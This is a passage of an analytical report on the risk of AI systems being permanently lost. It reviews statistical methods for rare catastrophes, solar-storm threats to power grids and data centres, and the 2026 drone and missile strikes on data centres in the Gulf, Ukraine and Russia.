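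In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), Kent argues that a clean record can rule out a high risk of disaster but not a smaller risk that most people would still find unacceptable. Before an American particle collider opened, physicists asked whether it might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that would convert everything around them. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions on the Moon, and the Moon has survived. If the collider had been almost certain to cause a disaster, then on the most conservative calculation about 10,000 dangerous strangelets would have formed on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them would have been about e^(−10,000). But if the collider had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving.

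Some analysts want a single best guess instead of an upper bound. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses 1/(3n) after n periods without a failure. This gives about 1 in 600,000 a year for 200,000 years, and 1 in 240 a year for 80 years of computers, which is a ninth of the 95% bound. Baum also applies the formula to the 77 years that nuclear weapons had then existed and gets a rate over a thousand times higher than the natural rate. That gap comes entirely from the lengths of the two records. The shorter record can rule out much less, so the gap is not evidence that the danger is a thousand times greater.

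### Why the human record is a poor guide to machines

Humanity's 200,000-year record covers only whether people died out, so we can't use it to estimate the rate of events that would destroy machines but not people. If a geomagnetic storm strong enough to wreck every power grid struck once every 1,000 years (an invented figure), humanity would have lived through about 200 of them. The record would look the same as it does now, because until recently there were no grids to wreck.

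Baum separates a risk into the hazard, the population exposed to it, and how vulnerable that population is. The Sun has probably changed little over human history, but people have become far more vulnerable to it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, a summary of Baum's paper, says space weather posed "essentially zero risk" for most of that time. It now threatens power grids, pipelines, satellites and railways.

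Baum's main objection is that human survival is weak evidence even about the dangers to human civilisation, which is only about 10,000 years old. The zero-event bound for the end of all civilisation everywhere is therefore about 0.03% a year. Today's AI systems also need chip factories and large power grids, for which the record is far shorter.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions could make a natural hazard worse, but argue that the old record still helps. For a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern life must have multiplied the danger by between 14 and 870. We can then judge whether air travel could plausibly have done that. The same check doesn't work for a hazard that harms only machines, because its earlier effect on people was zero, and any multiple of zero is zero.

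Estimates based on the human record can also be too high for a self-sufficient AI, because that record includes disease and failed harvests, which Finnveden and colleagues expect machines to survive.

### Survivorship bias

A record with no catastrophes may also be misleading because a catastrophe could have left nobody to report it. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) considers events that would sterilise a whole planet. The survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years doesn't show that such events are rare. Even if they struck a typical region of space every 10,000 years, every observer would still be on a planet that had escaped them so far.

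Tegmark and Bostrom solve this problem by using facts that observers could have found to be different. If something regularly turned planets into black holes, astronomers would probably have noticed the effects on the other planets in the solar system. An event that destroyed everything at the speed of light would leave no such trace, so for that case they use the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that such events hit a given planet less than about once per billion years.

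Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test whether the same bias makes the human record unreliable. In their simplest model, early humans have a constant chance each year of going extinct and a constant chance each year of becoming observers who can study their own past. If extinction typically takes 1,000 years and becoming observers typically takes a million, nearly all such species die out first. The few that become observers do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they see only a short history. A 200,000-year record would therefore still be strong evidence against an extinction rate that high. In this model, the bias raises the bounds on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

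The bias is severe only if becoming an observer takes a fixed time. If it always took 200,000 years, every species able to ask the question would have a record at least that long and could infer nothing about the rate from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible, since some African communities showed modern behaviour, such as making art, more than 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe. This also explains why they trust a long record and Tegmark and Bostrom do not, since humans probably didn't need 200,000 years to invent science, but intelligent life may well need billions of years to evolve.

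For machines, the bias depends on whether the event would also eliminate whoever makes the estimate. If every computer in the world had failed at some point since the 1940s, people could have survived to record it, so their record of such events is unbiased. An event that killed everyone and destroyed the machines could never appear in that record, so its absence is weaker evidence that such events are rare.

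An AI that estimated its hazard rate from its own long life would face a sharper form of this problem. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that their correction applies to a machine as much as to a person, if its ability to make the estimate depends on the rate. A researcher can make the same mistake with ordinary data. Examining 1,000 old models in an archive and finding that none has been lost doesn't show how often models are lost, because lost models aren't in the archive. The researcher can avoid this mistake by listing all the models that developers released in some past year and finding out what happened to each.

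### Extrapolating from smaller events

When the largest events are missing from the record, smaller ones may still show how quickly frequency falls with size. Extreme-value statistics makes this precise. The analyst picks a high threshold u, collects every event above it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. For a wide class of data, the chance that an event above u exceeds it by more than y is approximately

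(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the typical size of the excess and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, there is a maximum possible size.

The result is very sensitive to ξ. With ξ at zero, about 1 in 22,000 of the events above the threshold would exceed it by at least ten times σ. With ξ at 0.25 the share is 1 in 150, at 0.5 it is 1 in 36, and at −0.1 no event can be that large. An estimate of ξ from fifty recorded events would typically be off by about 0.15, which is too much to reliably tell zero from 0.25. The estimated share of events that large could then be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

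Data from elsewhere can extend a short record. *Risks for life on habitable planets from superflares of their host stars* (2017) uses data on very large flares from other stars to estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of a solar flare of about 10^36 ergs in the next century. This estimate is reliable only if the Sun behaves like those stars.

For AI systems, the largest events may also differ in kind from small ones. Most power cuts end when engineers repair a line. A blackout that lasted until the engineers ran out of food would end differently, and records of short power cuts, however many there were, would not show how often such a blackout happens.

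### Multiplying the steps to a disaster

Engineers often estimate the rate of a disaster from the chances of its causes. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to those causes. The analyst multiplies the chances when several things all have to go wrong, and adds them when any one of several causes is enough and the chances are small.

*Asteroid impact*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the chance that a volcanic eruption will directly kill over a million people by multiplying the chances of the conditions required. Eruptions of a certain size happen every 50 to 100 years, so the chance of one is roughly 10 to 20% per decade. About 1% of land is densely populated enough for such an eruption to kill that many people, and the post gives a 5 to 25% chance that they aren't evacuated in time. Multiplying the lowest numbers gives 0.005% per decade, and multiplying the highest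 gives 0.05%. The post's own range is narrower, 0.0066 to 0.038%, as you would get if the two uncertain inputs are unlikely to be both at their lowest or both at their highest.

The main weakness of a fault tree is that its steps may not be independent. For example, backups may share an administrator. Each number in the tree should be the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened, but people tend to use the everyday chance instead. A tree also leaves out any cause that its author didn't think of.

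Dependence between events also matters a great deal in the argument over self-sufficient AI. Suppose an AI would have to master ten industries to survive without people, and has an 80% chance of mastering each. If its success in each industry is independent of the others, its chance of mastering all ten is 11%. If one general skill decides all of them, as Cotra roughly expects, the chance is closer to 80%. She and Lee could therefore agree on how hard each industry is to master and still reach very different forecasts.

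### Asking experts

For dangers with no record, small events or reliable tree, we can only ask people who have studied them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give three reasons why such estimates are unreliable for human extinction: some of the events are extremely rare, others are wholly new, and many would involve several dangers acting together. All three also apply to the permanent loss of AI systems.

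A long list of past forecasts to compare with what happened would be good evidence of how accurate forecasters are. No such list can exist for extinction, since every forecast has to come from a world where it hasn't happened. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests testing forecasters on other questions and hoping their skill carries over, but it's hard to test whether it does.

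Experts can disagree widely about the chance of an event that has never happened. Estimates of the chance that the particle collider would cause a catastrophe ranged from 2 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000, a factor of 500. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance of advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad, depending on how the question was worded. Agreement doesn't prove that estimates are accurate. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century is close to the 19% chance of extinction by 2100 from a 2008 survey of specialists, but the two may not be independent, because people in a small field read each other's work.

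Ord warns that his estimates only show the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* expresses doubt that anyone knows the risks even that precisely. I expect this doubt is at least as justified for AI systems, which researchers have studied much less as possible victims.

### Adding rates, and rates that change

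The rates of independent dangers add up, and each danger's share of the total is the chance that it will be the one that eventually destroys the system. If a system faces one danger at 0.9% a year and another at 0.1%, its expected lifetime is 100 years. Removing the smaller danger raises this to only 111 years, while removing the larger one raises it to 1,000.

Chances over long periods don't add in the same way. If two independent dangers each have a 40% chance of striking within a century, the chance that at least one strikes is 64%, not 80%, because adding the two chances counts the futures in which both strike twice.

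If the rate varies, the chance of surviving depends only on its average over the period, so the zero-event bound applies to that average. Suppose the danger to the world's computers was negligible for 70 years and has been constant for the last ten. Then only those ten years count, and the bound on the present rate is 3/10, or 30% a year, instead of 3/80, or 3.75%.

Not knowing the rate is different from having a rate that changes. Suppose λ is constant but equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% a year. To find a system's chance of lasting 1,000 years, work out the chance under each rate and then average the two results. This gives about 50%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is true. Averaging the rates first would give about 0.5% a year and wrongly imply a chance of less than 1%. Someone who gives any real weight to Sandberg and Armstrong's optimism should therefore expect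 a fair chance of very long survival, even if the average rate is high.

### Risks that come only once

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, takes from Bostrom a distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk lasts as long as a situation does, so it accumulates every year, as the risk from asteroids does. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, and is over once the transition is. If a system has to pass through one step with a chance p of destruction and also faces a constant rate λ, its chance of lasting t years, including the step, is

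S(t) = (1 − p) × e^(−λt).

A 10% step risk lowers the chance of survival as much as about 105 years of risk at 0.1% a year. But spreading it over a century at 0.1% a year would be a mistake, because that would understate the risk in the year of the transition, when it is 10%, and keep counting it for decades after it has passed.

McAleese uses the distinction to ask whether humanity should delay superintelligent AI. He roughly guesses that each year of delay would cut the step risk from AI by about one percentage point and add only about 0.003% in accumulating risks from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage. He also says that other new technologies bring their own step risks, which could change the answer.

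AI systems would face steps too. If robots took over all the maintenance that people now do, the transition might fail, but it would no longer be a danger once it was complete. A step that recurs behaves like a state risk. A company that moves its stored models to new equipment every five years, with a 1% chance of losing them each time, has a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year from these moves.

### Ord's natural-risk figures

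McAleese quotes Ord's estimates of the chance that natural events will cause an existential catastrophe for humanity. The chance per century is about 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and, as mentioned earlier, 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. Because these probabilities are so small, dividing them by 100 gives the approximate yearly rates, which are 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 million respectively.

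Most of the total natural risk seems to come from volcanoes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a supervolcano is about 100 times as likely as asteroids and comets combined to cause a civilisation-threatening catastrophe in the next century. Multiplying the 1 in 1,000,000 risk from asteroids and comets by 100 gives 1 in 10,000, which equals the whole natural total. That is about 1 in 1,000,000 a year, close to the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year set by the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*.

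These figures are for humanity, so they leave out events that would disable machines but spare people. For an AI that depends on people, they are best treated as a minimum, because a natural disaster that ended humanity would end the AI too. The 80-year record of computers gives a maximum of 1 in 27 a year, about 37,000 times the minimum. An AI system would have a 99.99% chance of lasting a century at the minimum rate and about a 2% chance at the maximum.

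## Whether a solar storm could stop AI systems worldwide

A strong solar storm is the natural event most likely to disable machines without hurting people. As explained earlier, humanity's long survival is no guide to this danger. Better evidence comes from the storms of the past 170 years and the traces that older storms left in trees and ice.

### How a storm reaches a data centre

A solar storm can include a flare, energetic particles and a cloud of ejected gas. The flare is a burst of radiation that arrives in about eight minutes, disturbs the upper atmosphere and can block long-distance radio. A storm in November 2025 blacked out high-frequency radio across Europe, Africa and Asia for 30 minutes, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2025). Radio blackouts matter little to data centres, which communicate mostly through cables.

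The energetic particles, mainly protons, can damage satellites and flip bits in their chips, but the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field stop nearly all of them before they reach the ground. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026) counts 76 particle storms in about 80 years that were strong enough for instruments on the ground to detect. The strongest, in February 1956, peaked at 45 times the cosmic-ray background. Storms about 100 times stronger than modern ones have left traces in tree rings. If one of these raised the background 4,500-fold for five hours, and if cosmic rays caused every storage error in the CERN test described earlier, the storm would damage about six billionths of the stored data, which ordinary error correction could repair.

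The main danger to data centres on the ground is a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of magnetised gas that the Sun throws out. One in 1859 took about 18 hours to reach the Earth. If the cloud's magnetic field points south, it links up with the Earth's field and feeds energy into it. Strong currents then flow high in the atmosphere and make the magnetic field at the ground fluctuate. According to *A physics-engineering-economic model coupling approach for estimating the socioeconomic impacts* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024), these fluctuations induce an electric field in the ground, which drives slowly varying currents through long power lines and the transformers at their ends. These currents are typically 10 to 15 amperes but can reach 300 for a minute or two.

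Grid transformers are built for alternating current. A nearly steady extra current magnetises the iron core so strongly that it saturates during half of each cycle. The transformer then heats up, distorts the current passing through it and draws more reactive power, which the grid needs to hold its voltage steady. If this happens to many transformers at once, the voltage can collapse across the grid. The distorted current can also cause safety relays to disconnect working equipment. The slow part of the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere has similar effects, as Dahman describes in a report for the electricity research institute EPRI.

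A chip is too small to pick up much of this voltage. In a field of 30 volts per kilometre, about the strongest that researchers expect anywhere in the United States, a 100 km power line would pick up 3,000 volts. A chip 3 cm across would pick up less than a thousandth of a volt. A solar storm would therefore affect chips on the ground mostly through the grid that powers them.

### What past storms did

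Researchers usually measure a storm by how far it weakens the Earth's magnetic field near the equator, in nanotesla (nT). On quiet days the value stays within about 20 nT of zero.

The usual benchmark for a severe solar storm is the Carrington event of September 1859, when telegraph operators reported sparks, fires and electric shocks. In *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019) note that some stations were unusable for some hours, but find no evidence of economic harm. Few people depended on electricity then, so this is weak evidence that a similar storm would do little harm now.

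The storm of March 1989 reached 589 nT. It brought down the Hydro-Québec grid within 90 seconds, according to Space Weather Archive's *The Chance of Storms Just Doubled* (2021). More than six million people lost power, according to *Effects of Geomagnetic Disturbances on the Bulk Power System* (2012) by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Harvard University's *Scientists map the hidden electrical structure of the U.S* reports that the blackout lasted nine hours. Safety systems had shut the grid down to protect its transformers, and equipment damage cost no more than about $6.5 million.

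The storm of October 2003 reached only 383 nT, although one of its flares probably released more energy than the flare of 1859. A flare's energy is therefore a poor guide to the size of the storm on Earth. NERC's 2012 report still gave 1989 as the last time a storm disrupted a North American grid.

In May 2024 a storm reached 412 nT, according to the list in *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints on the Carrington Event* (2026). *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) compares currents measured at 47 sites on the American grid with model predictions. The USGS lists other notable storms in January and June 2025, and describes the effects of the November storm as minor.

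None of these storms kept a grid down for more than nine hours. Even the most basic class of data centre mentioned earlier has fuel for at least 12 hours, so a repeat of the Quebec blackout would probably not stop such a data centre if its generators started properly.

### How often a storm like that of 1859 strikes

The best-known estimate, from Riley's *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (2012), is a 12% chance per decade of a storm beyond 850 nT, or 1.3% a year. Riley assumed that storm sizes follow a power law, in which frequency falls by the same factor each time size doubles. Moriña and colleagues found that an exponential curve, in which frequency falls by the same factor with every additional 100 nT, fits the largest storms better. This curve makes the most extreme storms much rarer. Their estimate is a 0.92% chance per decade, or 0.09% a year.

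The two models differ more for larger storms. An early estimate put the Carrington event at 1,760 nT. A storm of that size is about eight times rarer than one of 850 nT in Riley's model, and about 56,000 times rarer in Moriña and colleagues' model.

Later estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve. *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) gives a 10.3% chance per decade with a power law and 3.0% with a lognormal curve, which has a thinner tail. A review for the foundation Open Philanthropy had already criticised Riley's 2012 estimate for assuming a fat tail. The choice of data also matters. *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* (Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2015) also uses a lognormal curve but gives 1.13 storms per century, nearly four times the rate in Riley and Love's lognormal estimate.

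*Extreme solar events* (2022) collects studies with waiting times from 49 to 333 years, while *The Sun and Space Weather* (2022) classes the Carrington event as a 1,000-year storm. *Using the aa index over the last 14 solar cycles* draws on an older magnetic index to cover about 150 years.

| Estimate for a storm of about 850 nT or more | Chance per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Riley | 1.3% | – |
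| Love and colleagues, 2015 | 1.1% | 0.4–2.4% |
| Riley and Love, power law | 1.1% | 0.09–2.1% |
| *Extreme solar events*, median of published studies | 1.1% | 0.3–2.0% |
| *Using the aa index over the last 14 solar cycles*, for 809 nT | 0.7% | – |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | 0.3% | 0.06–0.9% |
| *The Sun and Space Weather* | 0.1% | – |
| Moriña and colleagues | 0.09% | 0.05–0.19% |

The lowest estimates are hard to reconcile with the older record. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) conservatively estimates that the 1872 storm reached at least 834 nT, and ranks it with the storms of 1859 and 1921 as one of the three largest ever observed. Moriña and colleagues' model predicts 1.37 storms beyond 800 nT every 1,000 years, yet three have probably struck in the past 167. Their data begin in 1957 and contain no storm that large. They also assume that nothing comparable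 has happened since 1859. Counting from 1921 instead raises their estimate only to about 1% per decade, so the short record is the bigger problem. The two storms after 1859 imply a rate of about 1.2% a year, though a rate based on two events is very uncertain.

The size of the benchmark is also uncertain. Love, Rigler and colleagues (2024), in *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm*, estimate 964 nT with the most extreme reading from an observatory in India and 866 nT without it. In Moriña and colleagues' model, a storm of 964 nT is four times rarer than one of 850 nT.

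Storms the size of the one in 1989 are more frequent. *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities* (Love, 2021) gives a 24.6% chance of a stronger storm per 11-year solar cycle, or about 2.6% a year. *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure* cites an estimate of 37% per decade for a comparable storm, or 4.6% a year.

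### Evidence of larger outbursts

The Sun has also produced particle storms far larger than any that instruments have recorded. When the particles strike the atmosphere, they create radioactive carbon, beryllium and chlorine, which end up in tree rings and ice. The 2026 review by Vasilyev and colleagues lists seven confirmed storms and two candidates over 15,000 years, and gives a rate of roughly one every 1,500 years, or a 0.07% chance each year. A strong one could deliver more solar particles than 1,000 years of ordinary activity, though ancient societies seem not to have noticed any of these storms.

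These particle storms do not always coincide with large geomagnetic storms. *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints on the Carrington Event* reports no spike of radioactive chlorine in polar ice from 1859, so the most famous geomagnetic storm, which occurred that year, came without an extreme particle storm. The tree-ring record therefore cannot be used to estimate how often power grids would fail.

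Other stars provide a third kind of evidence. *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of four years of Kepler space telescope observations of 56,450 stars. The search found 2,889 superflares, defined as flares much more energetic than the Sun's. Those above 10^34 erg, more than ten times the energy of any solar flare of the space age, occurred at a rate of 0.86 per star per century. The rate was nearly the same among the most Sun-like stars.

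Earlier studies found much lower rates. In 2021, for example, Okamoto and colleagues estimated about one such flare every 6,000 years, or 0.017% a year. To avoid mistaking a neighbouring star's flare for the target's, earlier researchers excluded around 70% of the stars and set a higher threshold for detection. They also left out stars whose rotation they could not measure, a group that would often include the Sun. The 2024 team instead located each flare within the telescope's images, which let them keep more stars and count fainter flares.

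Researchers still disagree about whether the Sun behaves like those stars. The 2024 team's extrapolation from ordinary solar flares gives 0.41% a year, while another, from X-ray records of the Sun, gives at most 0.0001%. *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025) argues that the Sun has probably had no superflare in the past 1,000 years, because even the large event of AD 774–775 found in tree rings seems too small to be one. If the chance were 0.86% a year, the probability of no superflares in 1,000 years would be about 1 in 5,600. But Vasilyev and colleagues suggested in 2024 that superflares may rarely come with extreme particle storms, in which case most would leave no trace in tree rings.

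Even if the superflare rate applied to the Sun, grids would not fail at that rate, because mass ejections rather than flares cause the currents that solar storms induce in power lines. Simulations suggest that strong magnetic fields on active stars can hold back the ejection from a very large flare. A flare that threatened human extinction would have to be larger still. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites an estimate that flares 100,000 times as energetic as the Carrington event occur once every 20 million years.

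### Days or years without power

The claim that a severe storm could cripple power grids for years comes largely from *Severe Space Weather Events* (2008), a National Research Council report on an American workshop. It includes an estimate that such a storm would cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year and that recovery would take 4 to 10 years. The report presents the views of individual participants, which the Council did not adopt as its own findings. The fear is that a storm would burn out more large transformers at once than utilities have spares to replace.

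Kappenman, who has long warned about this danger, argues that the standard storm indices don't show the sharp disturbances that do the damage. These can sometimes be ten times larger than engineers previously knew, and he thinks grids are becoming more vulnerable to them. If so, the 1989 storm is a poor guide to the worst case.

NERC expects far less damage. In comments submitted after a technical conference, NERC (2012) warned of voltage collapse and the loss of "a limited number of vulnerable transformers". According to Power Magazine, these were mostly transformers of certain designs or near the end of their lives. Restoring a grid after a voltage collapse is much quicker than replacing many burnt-out transformers, as the nine-hour blackout in Quebec suggests. A collapse can also protect equipment, because storm currents overheat a transformer only while it is in service. A grid that stayed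 up through a long storm might suffer more permanent damage than one that failed in the first two minutes.

*Mapping a Carrington storm* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a storm like that of 1859 would produce electric fields 55% stronger than those of March 1989. If the grid were unchanged, currents would rise in proportion, so a transformer that carried 50 amperes per phase in 1989 would carry about 78. That is just over the 75-ampere limit that Oughton and colleagues take from NERC's guidance on overheating. Their model gives losses of $6 billion to more than $10 billion a day, or around a tenth of American output. It leaves out voltage collapse, so the true losses could be higher.

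The evidence for outages lasting days, or perhaps weeks, is stronger than the evidence for outages lasting years, because it comes from a real grid collapse and recovery, while the 4-to-10-year figure comes from a scenario. USGS also describes disruptions of days or weeks as the worst case. But both estimates are extrapolations, since no modern grid has been through a storm much larger than the one in 1989.

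A data centre with 12 hours of fuel could run through a nine-hour blackout, but in one lasting several days it would need a delivery on the day of the storm and another every 12 hours after that. The fuel depots may also have lost power, and hospitals and water systems would compete for the remaining fuel. A week-long blackout could therefore stop many data centres without damaging anything inside them. If power stayed off for years, only the few sites with their own supply could keep running.

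A single storm is unlikely to stop AI systems everywhere at once. Ground currents are usually strongest towards the poles, and they depend heavily on the local rock. Within Virginia alone, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, the electric field in the ground ranges from 0.05 to about 30 volts per kilometre on Love and colleagues' map. *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards* (2026) finds that power systems in the United States had trouble in 1989 where the ground's electrical properties favoured strong fields. A model with copies on several continents would probably still be running somewhere.

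### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in orbit would be much more exposed, because it would have no atmosphere above it to stop the particles. Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin warn that an extreme particle storm could destroy the world's spacecraft almost at once, except probably those in low orbits near the equator, where the Earth's magnetic field protects them best. But a low orbit that keeps solar panels in nearly constant sunlight passes close to the poles, so the operator of a solar-powered data centre would have to choose between steady power and the best protection.

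A particle storm that delivered 1,000 years' worth of solar particles would expose a satellite designed for ten years of ordinary activity to 100 times as many particles as it would normally receive in its working life. The chance of such a storm is 0.07% a year, or about 0.35% over a five-year mission. But a single storm could affect many satellites, so an owner with ten copies of an AI system on ten satellites could lose them all.

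Geomagnetic storms could also cause satellites to collide. They heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites in low orbits, making their positions harder to predict. Operators can usually steer a satellite out of the way of another, but not if radiation has disabled its computer. If operators lost control of many satellites at once, some might collide, and the debris could destroy others long after the storm. Satellites would also be much harder to repair than equipment on the ground.

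The weights would survive if the owner had kept a copy on Earth, but any memory that running instances had not sent down would be lost with the satellites.

### Interruption or permanent loss

A solar storm would almost certainly interrupt a model on the ground, but the weights would remain readable, and people could restart the machines when power returned. Magnetic tape lasts much longer than even the pessimistic estimate of 4 to 10 years for recovery.

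A model would be permanently lost only if the blackout caused a collapse so severe that nobody ever rebuilt the means of running it. Suppose a Carrington-sized storm has a 1% chance of striking each year, and one in 1,000 such storms leads to such a collapse. The risk of permanent loss from storms would then be 0.001% a year, or 1 in 100,000. The one in 1,000 is only illustrative, because there is no record to estimate it from. If a restored copy counts as a new system, storms add little to the risk, because ordinary shutdowns end instances far more often.

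Engineers need to know how many large transformers a Carrington-sized storm would destroy to tell whether recovery would take days or years. They know a lot about the ground beneath the American grid from an 18-year survey of more than 1,800 locations. Enlit reports that the results feed a live map of electric fields, which might one day let operators reroute power during a storm. Measurements inside the grid are much sparser. Electric current readings from May 2024 are available for 47 sites, while the data that Oughton and colleagues started from include about 60,000 substations.

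Utilities could record the current and internal temperature of most of their large transformers during the next storm of around 400 nT. Engineers could then scale the currents up to the strength of the 1859 storm and estimate how many transformers would burn out. If the number is smaller than the stock of spares, power should return within days or weeks. If the number is several times larger, the 2008 estimate would deserve much more weight.

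## What nuclear war and attacks on data centres would do to computing

In a war, an attacker can choose which data centres to hit and can destroy the building, the power supply or both, whereas a solar storm can cut off the electricity but leaves the building standing. On 1 March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure.

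### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran sent the drones in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks that had begun the day before. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes the strikes as probably the first deliberate air attacks on data centres. An Iranian news agency claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres support its enemies' military and intelligence work. The American military uses Amazon's cloud service, AWS, for some of its work, including running Anthropic's Claude. An AI that is useful in war gives an enemy a reason to bomb the data centre it runs in, although nobody has said publicly whether these strikes interrupted the military's work.

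One UAE site caught fire, and the fire service shut off its grid power and generators while fighting it, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Backup fuel doesn't help when the generators are off. The strikes also damaged buildings, and firefighting water damaged equipment. Around 60 AWS services went down, and banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region had outages.

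AWS first expected to reconnect the burning site within several hours, then said recovery would take at least a day. By 30 April it expected recovery in the UAE to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In late October, nearly eight months after the strikes, AWS had still not restored service in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE, as EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports.

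AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more separate data centres, so that if a fire or local power cut disables one zone, the others can take over. The March strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so the usual recovery plans failed, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. In April the war damaged a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole Bahrain region went offline. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain data centre, and Iranian state media claimed it was destroyed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

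In September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Most customers had already restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. After the first strike, AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move, and most did so before the second zone failed in April (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). Copies in another region therefore survived, while a copy in a second Bahrain zone lasted only about a month after the first strike.

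### Strikes on data centres in Ukraine and Russia

Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres in late September 2026, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). After a strike on Kyiv on 25 September, the company Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites. Another strike on the city the next day forced Cosmonova to shut down its data centre, which interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

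Ukraine retaliated with drone strikes on three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, between 8 and 11 October. It then hit one belonging to the bank Sberbank and one serving the social network VKontakte. Yandex had practised for losing one centre but not three in four days, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*. The sites Ukraine hit held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months (The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026)).

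Yandex eventually restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. It could not recover the other 2.84% because the strikes had wrecked the equipment and those customers had no backups on the platform (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). Yandex says customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, and it now turns backups on by default for new virtual machines (Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*). The data permanently lost in the Daejeon fire also had no backups.

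The struck Yandex sites also housed the company's three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models. Outside observers expected fire and soot to have ruined much of the equipment. Yandex later claimed that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The company has an interest in playing down its losses, but the claim is plausible because an attacker can shut down a data centre by hitting its outdoor cooling units without damaging the servers. If the machines did burn, sanctions would make their American-designed chips hard to replace.

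Ukraine had also stored critical data in allied countries, whereas Russian rules require companies to keep data in Russia. A former head of Yandex Ukraine estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones (The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*). A Russian company that follows the rules could therefore lose every copy of its data in attacks on a single country.

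These two wars damaged at least 15 data centres in 2026. The world has more than 10,000, so the average chance of such damage was below 0.2% that year, but Yandex lost the use of half its sites within four days. A single worldwide hazard rate would therefore mislead almost any owner. A model with copies on several continents would have lost some capacity but kept running, and no published account mentions an AI model that lost its last copy. The attacks show that states are willing to bomb data centres, which is an assumption behind the strategy of deterrence by sabotage.

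### How likely a nuclear war is

A nuclear war could hit data centres in many countries within hours, leaving their customers little time to move elsewhere. Estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war differ widely, partly because they cover different events.

The simplest method uses the historical record. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By the zero-event rule, 81 years without such use puts an upper bound of 3.7% on the chance of it in any given year.

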